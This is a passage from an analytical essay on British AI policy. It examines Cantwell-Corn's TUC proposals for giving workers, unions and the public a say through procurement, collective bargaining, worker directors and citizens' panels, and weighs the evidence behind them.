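Both sides now want binding rules. Cantwell-Corn told MPs that transparency about algorithms was "a minimum" and that, without a legal floor, bad employers would undercut good ones. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said transparency was no longer enough and called for binding regulation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. His company made a similar argument about competition, warning that without global coordination, companies would have to make safety decisions under pressure from rivals. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI's safety before it was too late, according to Fortune (2026).

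They also agree that companies should not check their own work. One of Burnham's four proposed guardrails would let independent experts examine how developers manage risks, and he told MPs that the experts might work inside the laboratories. Mills' sources, who feared that executives would choose profit over safety, are employees with knowledge that their managers may prefer to ignore. Worker voice is meant to address this situation. Cantwell-Corn could therefore argue that protecting staff who speak up helps guard against extreme risk, although he does not do so in the TUC report or in his evidence.

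The camps still differ over priorities, and experts do not agree either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. The centralisation of power was also one of the complaints in the letter.

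The deeper difference is over who counts as an expert. Rachel Coldicutt, who organised an alternative forum on the eve of the Bletchley summit, wrote that AI safety is mainly "an issue of power and influence" that technologists treat as a puzzle (Coldicutt (2023), in *AI Safety is a Social Problem*). Leicht doubts that people without a relevant background can contribute productively to discussions of existential risk.

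Each is right about a different kind of decision. Consulting the public will not establish whether a model is deceiving its testers, because that is a technical question. But how much danger a country should accept in return for faster medical research or economic growth is a political question, and engineers have no better claim to decide it than other members of the public.

Burnham's approach gives that second decision to "elected governments serving the public". While preparing it, he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, planned to call OpenAI's, and took advice from the AI Security Institute and other leaders. His announcement mentions no union or community group. His guardrails would give the public information about the risks and grounds for confidence, but no part in setting the limits. The letter's complaint about who takes part therefore applies more today than its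 complaint about the agenda. Cantwell-Corn's own proposal for the institute would not change this, because it would involve unions only in research about work and the economy.

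## How workers and communities would be given a say

Deliberative processes such as citizens' assemblies are one way to let the public help set limits on AI. Cantwell-Corn's colleagues at Connected by Data have done most of the work on these, while his own proposals are mainly about workers. He wants workers to help choose the AI that public bodies buy, and he wants unions to have legal backing when they bargain over AI.

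### Citizens' assemblies and panels

Organisers usually choose the members by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population. This kind of group suits decisions that affect nearly everyone, such as whether police should scan faces in the street, and it works best before ministers have committed to a position.

Ministers can ignore a panel's recommendations, as Tennison complained. Organisers also choose the question, so a department that has already decided to buy a system can ask a panel how to introduce it without asking whether to buy it. Since a panel takes up days of people's time, no council could hold one for every piece of software. Connected by Data's earlier proposal for recruitment software is more practical because it limits the public's part to general rules.

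Cantwell-Corn supports public involvement in general terms. His August 2025 report for the TUC cites polling in which over half of voters wanted workers, unions and the public to help steer technology. But the formal roles he proposes go mostly to workers and unions. He wants the British public to know the trade-offs of data centres' water and electricity use, but doesn't ask for them to help weigh those trade-offs. A report for a union federation naturally focuses on workers, so this doesn't show that he opposes citizens' panels.

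### Workers and public purchasing

British public bodies pay private technology suppliers £14 billion a year, and Cantwell-Corn wants them to use that money to change what suppliers offer. He thinks public bodies should build AI systems themselves by default and buy only where they lack the capacity. When they buy, staff would take part at every stage, from defining the problem to writing the tender, designing the system and putting it into use.

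The early stages matter most because once a council has signed a contract for software that schedules home visits, care workers can ask for different settings, but it is too late to ask whether the council needed the software. Some deals would bypass the process altogether. Cantwell-Corn notes that the government has signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere outside normal procurement, so workers had no tender to influence.

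Involving staff also takes time and money, especially if every school has to examine the same product. Cantwell-Corn wants public bodies to buy together, mainly to get better terms from suppliers. This would also let one group of teachers check a product for many schools.

In December 2024 the Welsh Government adopted guidance that sets out a process of this kind for software that manages staff. In *Helping Welsh workers win new standards on AI at work*, Cantwell-Corn (2025) says he contributed to the guidance as a member of an AI reference group at TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh arm. Sargeant (2024), the minister who published it, described it as the joint work of government, public sector employers and unions, so Cantwell-Corn was one contributor among many.

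The Workforce Partnership Council's *Managing technology that manages people* (2024) applies to tasks such as recruitment, shift allocation and monitoring in public bodies under Welsh control. Employers and unions start by listing all the software that already manages staff. Before buying or building anything new, they ask whether there is evidence that they need technology, whether the task suits it and whether the organisation is ready. They can also agree to rule out some uses, such as emotion recognition or automating any part of a disciplinary process. Then they assess the risks to privacy and equality and the risks from the algorithm, and they should go ahead only if both sides consider the remaining risks acceptable.

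Read literally, that last condition gives unions something close to a veto. But this is guidance, and elsewhere it describes worker representatives as stakeholders whom employers should encourage to give feedback. Welsh public bodies do have a legal duty to work in partnership with their unions, and anyone can report a failure to the Social Partnership Council. An employer that discussed the risks in good faith and then bought the software anyway would arguably have met that duty. Williams says in *Guidance on using AI and algorithmic management in the Welsh public sector* that unions and public bodies have a mandate to "adapt and adopt" the guidance, so much also depends on local negotiation.

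The guidance does not explicitly cover generative AI that staff use in their own work, so it offers little help to a teacher whose school buys a chatbot for planning lessons. Connected by Data and TUC Cymru have since produced a 12-page toolkit on buying digital and AI systems in general, which partly fills this gap. Like the guidance, it isn't binding.

Almost two years after the guidance appeared, TUC Cymru was still complaining that employers often exclude workers from discussions about introducing AI (Shipton, 2026, *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces*). Its accompanying study, *Worker-centred technology*, developed from a workshop with 20 union representatives, too few to show how many public bodies follow the guidance.

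### The Legal Aid Agency's claims system

Cantwell-Corn's main British example of what happens without worker involvement is the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for legal aid cases. In April 2016 it introduced a system that partly automated the assessment of barristers' claims. It did not consult the caseworkers who assessed the claims, and gave them only weak ways to report problems afterwards.

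According to Connected by Data's *What happens when workers are ignored during digital transformation?*, the system's error rate was 19 per cent at one point, compared with 3 per cent for caseworkers. The agency overpaid barristers and then had to audit and correct the payments, which added to the caseworkers' workload.

The case supports his argument because consultation would plausibly have helped. The software accepted some barristers' submissions without question. People who check claims for a living know which ones need a second look, and they could have told the designers before the launch. A representative of PCS, the civil service union, was later central to identifying the fault and getting it resolved, so the workers' knowledge proved useful even though nobody had asked for it.

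But we can't tell how many of the 160 extra mistakes consultation would have prevented, because no similar agency consulted its staff and then introduced the same system. The agency had also been through extensive budget cuts, staff complained about a lack of training, and there were major outages in 2019 and 2020. The agency might also have caught the errors without consultation through better testing, such as running the software on old claims that caseworkers had already checked.

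The two error rates may not be comparable either. The 19 per cent figure could come from the system's worst period, and caseworkers may have been handling different claims. The summary in Cantwell-Corn's TUC report leaves out the words "at one point" and the budget cuts, which makes the case look more clear-cut than it is.

Lawyers protested during the pilots and the agency went ahead anyway, so it might well have ignored its own caseworkers too. This is a good argument for letting workers delay a launch, but it suggests that consulting them without giving them that power would have achieved little.

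The caseworkers' interests happened to match the taxpayers' in this case because the errors hurt both. If the software had been more accurate than the staff, taxpayers would have gained but caseworkers might have lost their jobs, so their union would have had good reason to oppose a system that worked. People who depend on legal aid have their own interests, which neither the caseworkers nor the barristers were there to represent.

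### Bargaining and new legal rights

Bargaining gives a union more power than consultation does, because its members can strike if the talks fail. But many employers regard new technology as a matter for management alone. A British union can use a statutory procedure to force an unwilling employer to recognise it, and the employer must then negotiate on pay, hours and holidays. Cantwell-Corn wants the government to add training, the organisation of work and new technology, including AI, to that list.

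Unions have already negotiated a few agreements on AI. The TUC's summer 2026 newsletter reported that Equity, the performers' union, had reached an agreement with independent television producers in Wales that includes stronger rules on digital recreations of performers and more openness about the use of AI. PCS has a model agreement that it wants the Cabinet Office to sign.

Most private sector workers in the UK have no union to negotiate for them. Cantwell-Corn told the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that collective bargaining covers 88 per cent of workers in Sweden but only 13 per cent in the UK's private sector. The Swedish figure includes the public sector, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the gap between the two private sectors would still be very large.

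Cantwell-Corn thinks strong unions also make workers more open to AI, because workers then expect a share of the gains. He quoted a Swedish trade unionist who told him, "We don't fear new technology. We fear old technology". He added that Denmark has the highest AI adoption among comparable countries. He acknowledged that Denmark differs from Britain in other ways, and a skilled workforce or good digital infrastructure could by themselves explain its lead.

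Cantwell-Corn's plan relies on bargaining, but he points out that unions are scarce in some of the industries most exposed to AI, from platform work to professional services. This is a serious weakness. He proposes bargaining for whole sectors, as the government plans to do in social care, so that standards would also apply to firms without a union. Ministers would have to create the framework for each new sector, and unions would then need enough members there to negotiate from a strong position.

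New legal rights could reach workers sooner. Under the TUC's model AI and Employment Bill, employers would have to assess an AI system's effects on workers before deploying it and keep a human accountable for high-risk decisions such as hiring or discipline. Workers would gain information and a chance to object. But employers would be assessing their own plans, so they could easily treat the assessment as paperwork to complete after making the decision.

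Cantwell-Corn also wants the workforce to elect a third of the directors at companies with more than 250 staff. On a board of nine, the three directors elected by workers would hear about plans to automate jobs before managers carried them out, but the other six could outvote them. The three would probably have more influence over large investments than over the software that sets shifts at one depot, since boards seldom discuss such software.

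He would involve unions even earlier, in decisions about which technologies the state helps to develop. UK Research and Innovation, which received £25 billion of public money between 2022 and 2025, would have to engage with unions when it sets strategy, awards funding and evaluates technologies that directly affect work. He takes this idea partly from the United States, where the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required a new directorate of the National Science Foundation to include unions. In 2024 the AFL-CIO agreed a five-year partnership with the foundation. Cantwell-Corn says the second Trump administration is threatening such programmes.

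Unions would also help develop and test regulations, and regulators would have to give workers' welfare the same standing as consumers'. Equal standing is a reasonable correction, since the competition regulator now focuses on consumers, but it doesn't settle what the regulator should do when the two groups' interests conflict, as they would if an energy company replaced its call centre with a chatbot and cut its prices. People who are neither customers nor staff would have no part in that decision.

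At the hearing in July, Martha Lane-Fox, a former president of the British Chambers of Commerce, raised concerns about cost. She told the Business and Trade Committee that small firms already feel that regulations are everywhere, and that she would rather make existing rules work better before adding many more. The TUC's proposals partly meet this objection because small companies would not need worker directors. But a firm with 20 staff that used AI to choose whom to hire could still face an assessment, and would probably have nobody qualified to do one.

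### Evidence from unions, MPs and a poll

The most direct test of whether unions can take on this work is a seven-month programme that Connected by Data and the TUC ran with nine unions representing education workers. It led to a joint statement from ten unions asking for educators to have a central role in every stage of AI adoption. According to Connected by Data's *Giving workers a powerful say*, officers became more knowledgeable and confident, several unions created dedicated AI lead roles, and all nine finished with substantive work under way.

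These are the organisers' own findings, and there was no comparison group. They concern what happened inside the unions, so they don't show that any school bought different software or that pupils learned more. The organisers reported that concentrating on collective bargaining built momentum, while covering more issues gave unions a more comprehensive approach but had less immediate impact. The TUC is now planning a follow-up project on AI disputes in workplaces.

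MPs asked Cantwell-Corn for examples of employers that involve staff well. He replied that there were "not loads of case studies" and that he probably had a selection bias, because the TUC tends to hear about problems. If he mainly hears about failed systems whose users had no say, he can't tell how often such systems succeed, or how often consultation fails to prevent a bad one.

Other witnesses had somewhat better evidence. The economist Carl-Benedikt Frey said the most productive firms during the computer revolution tended to let lower-level staff make decisions, because new technology requires experimentation. This supports giving staff more freedom, but a firm can do that without recognising a union. Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work said research in several disciplines linked staff involvement to better results. In eight case studies, her institute found isolated examples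 of good practice, but no organisation that involved staff systematically at every level.

Cantwell-Corn also told the committee that 80 per cent of workers surveyed by the Communication Workers Union had never been told about AI being deployed in their workplaces. He did not say how many people answered or how the union chose them. Some may work in places that have not introduced AI, so there would have been nothing to tell them. The figure is worrying if most of them do work with AI, because people can't influence a system they don't know about.

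In a Survation online panel poll of 2,605 adults in July 2025, published by the TUC, 50 per cent said workers and unions should have an equal say with business in shaping AI, while 17 per cent disagreed. The TUC called this a majority, but it is exactly half, and about a third took neither side. The TUC's press release doesn't include the wording of the question. Half of voters also said they would trust AI in public services more if workers were actively involved. Among Black voters the figure was 72 per cent, though it probably comes from a small part of the sample. The published results don't show whether people would accept slower or more expensive services in return for workers' involvement.

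### Whether workers can make employers listen

Employers and ministers would have to give up some control for any of this to happen. In a July 2026 article for the TUC, *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now*, Cantwell-Corn argues that workers are in a good position to demand that they do. Only one in six British firms is taking up AI, he writes, and the promised productivity gains have not appeared. Employers need their staff's knowledge to make the technology useful, but many workers hide their use of AI for fear of being given more work. Politicians also need voters to accept AI, but seven in ten people in Britain are worried about its economic effects.

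He wants workers to use this leverage to make employers explain what problem an AI system is supposed to solve, and to claim a share of any gains through higher pay or shorter hours. He also wants the government to give workers a legal right to shape high-impact AI. According to the TUC, Meta paused a plan to collect data from workers' screens to train AI agents after a backlash from staff, which is some evidence that pressure works.

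The argument is convincing for office work in which employees have to decide how to use a new tool, but much weaker where a company can do without those employees. Two days before the article appeared, Cantwell-Corn told MPs that companies introducing driverless cars don't need to engage drivers at all. He also described 500 job cuts at British Gas call centres, where customers now use chatbots. The remaining staff get the angriest callers and the hardest problems, but he said the company refused to discuss it when they asked for their pay to reflect this.

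The leverage workers get from their knowledge may also be temporary. Ford rehired 300 experienced engineers after an AI system for checking quality failed. Cantwell-Corn told the Business and Trade Committee that the company intended to let them go once they had trained the machines. The TUC inferred that intention, since the executive it quotes said only that the most experienced people needed to train the tools. If the inference is right, the engineers should negotiate before they do the training.

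The committee had not published a report on AI and the workforce by early December 2026. In November it published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), under its new name, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The MPs concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, with advice from research, innovation and academic institutions. They listed ten gaps in Britain's safety framework, including insufficient protection for whistleblowers. Closing that gap would help employees who raise concerns, but the list does not include the lack of a formal role for unions or affected communities.
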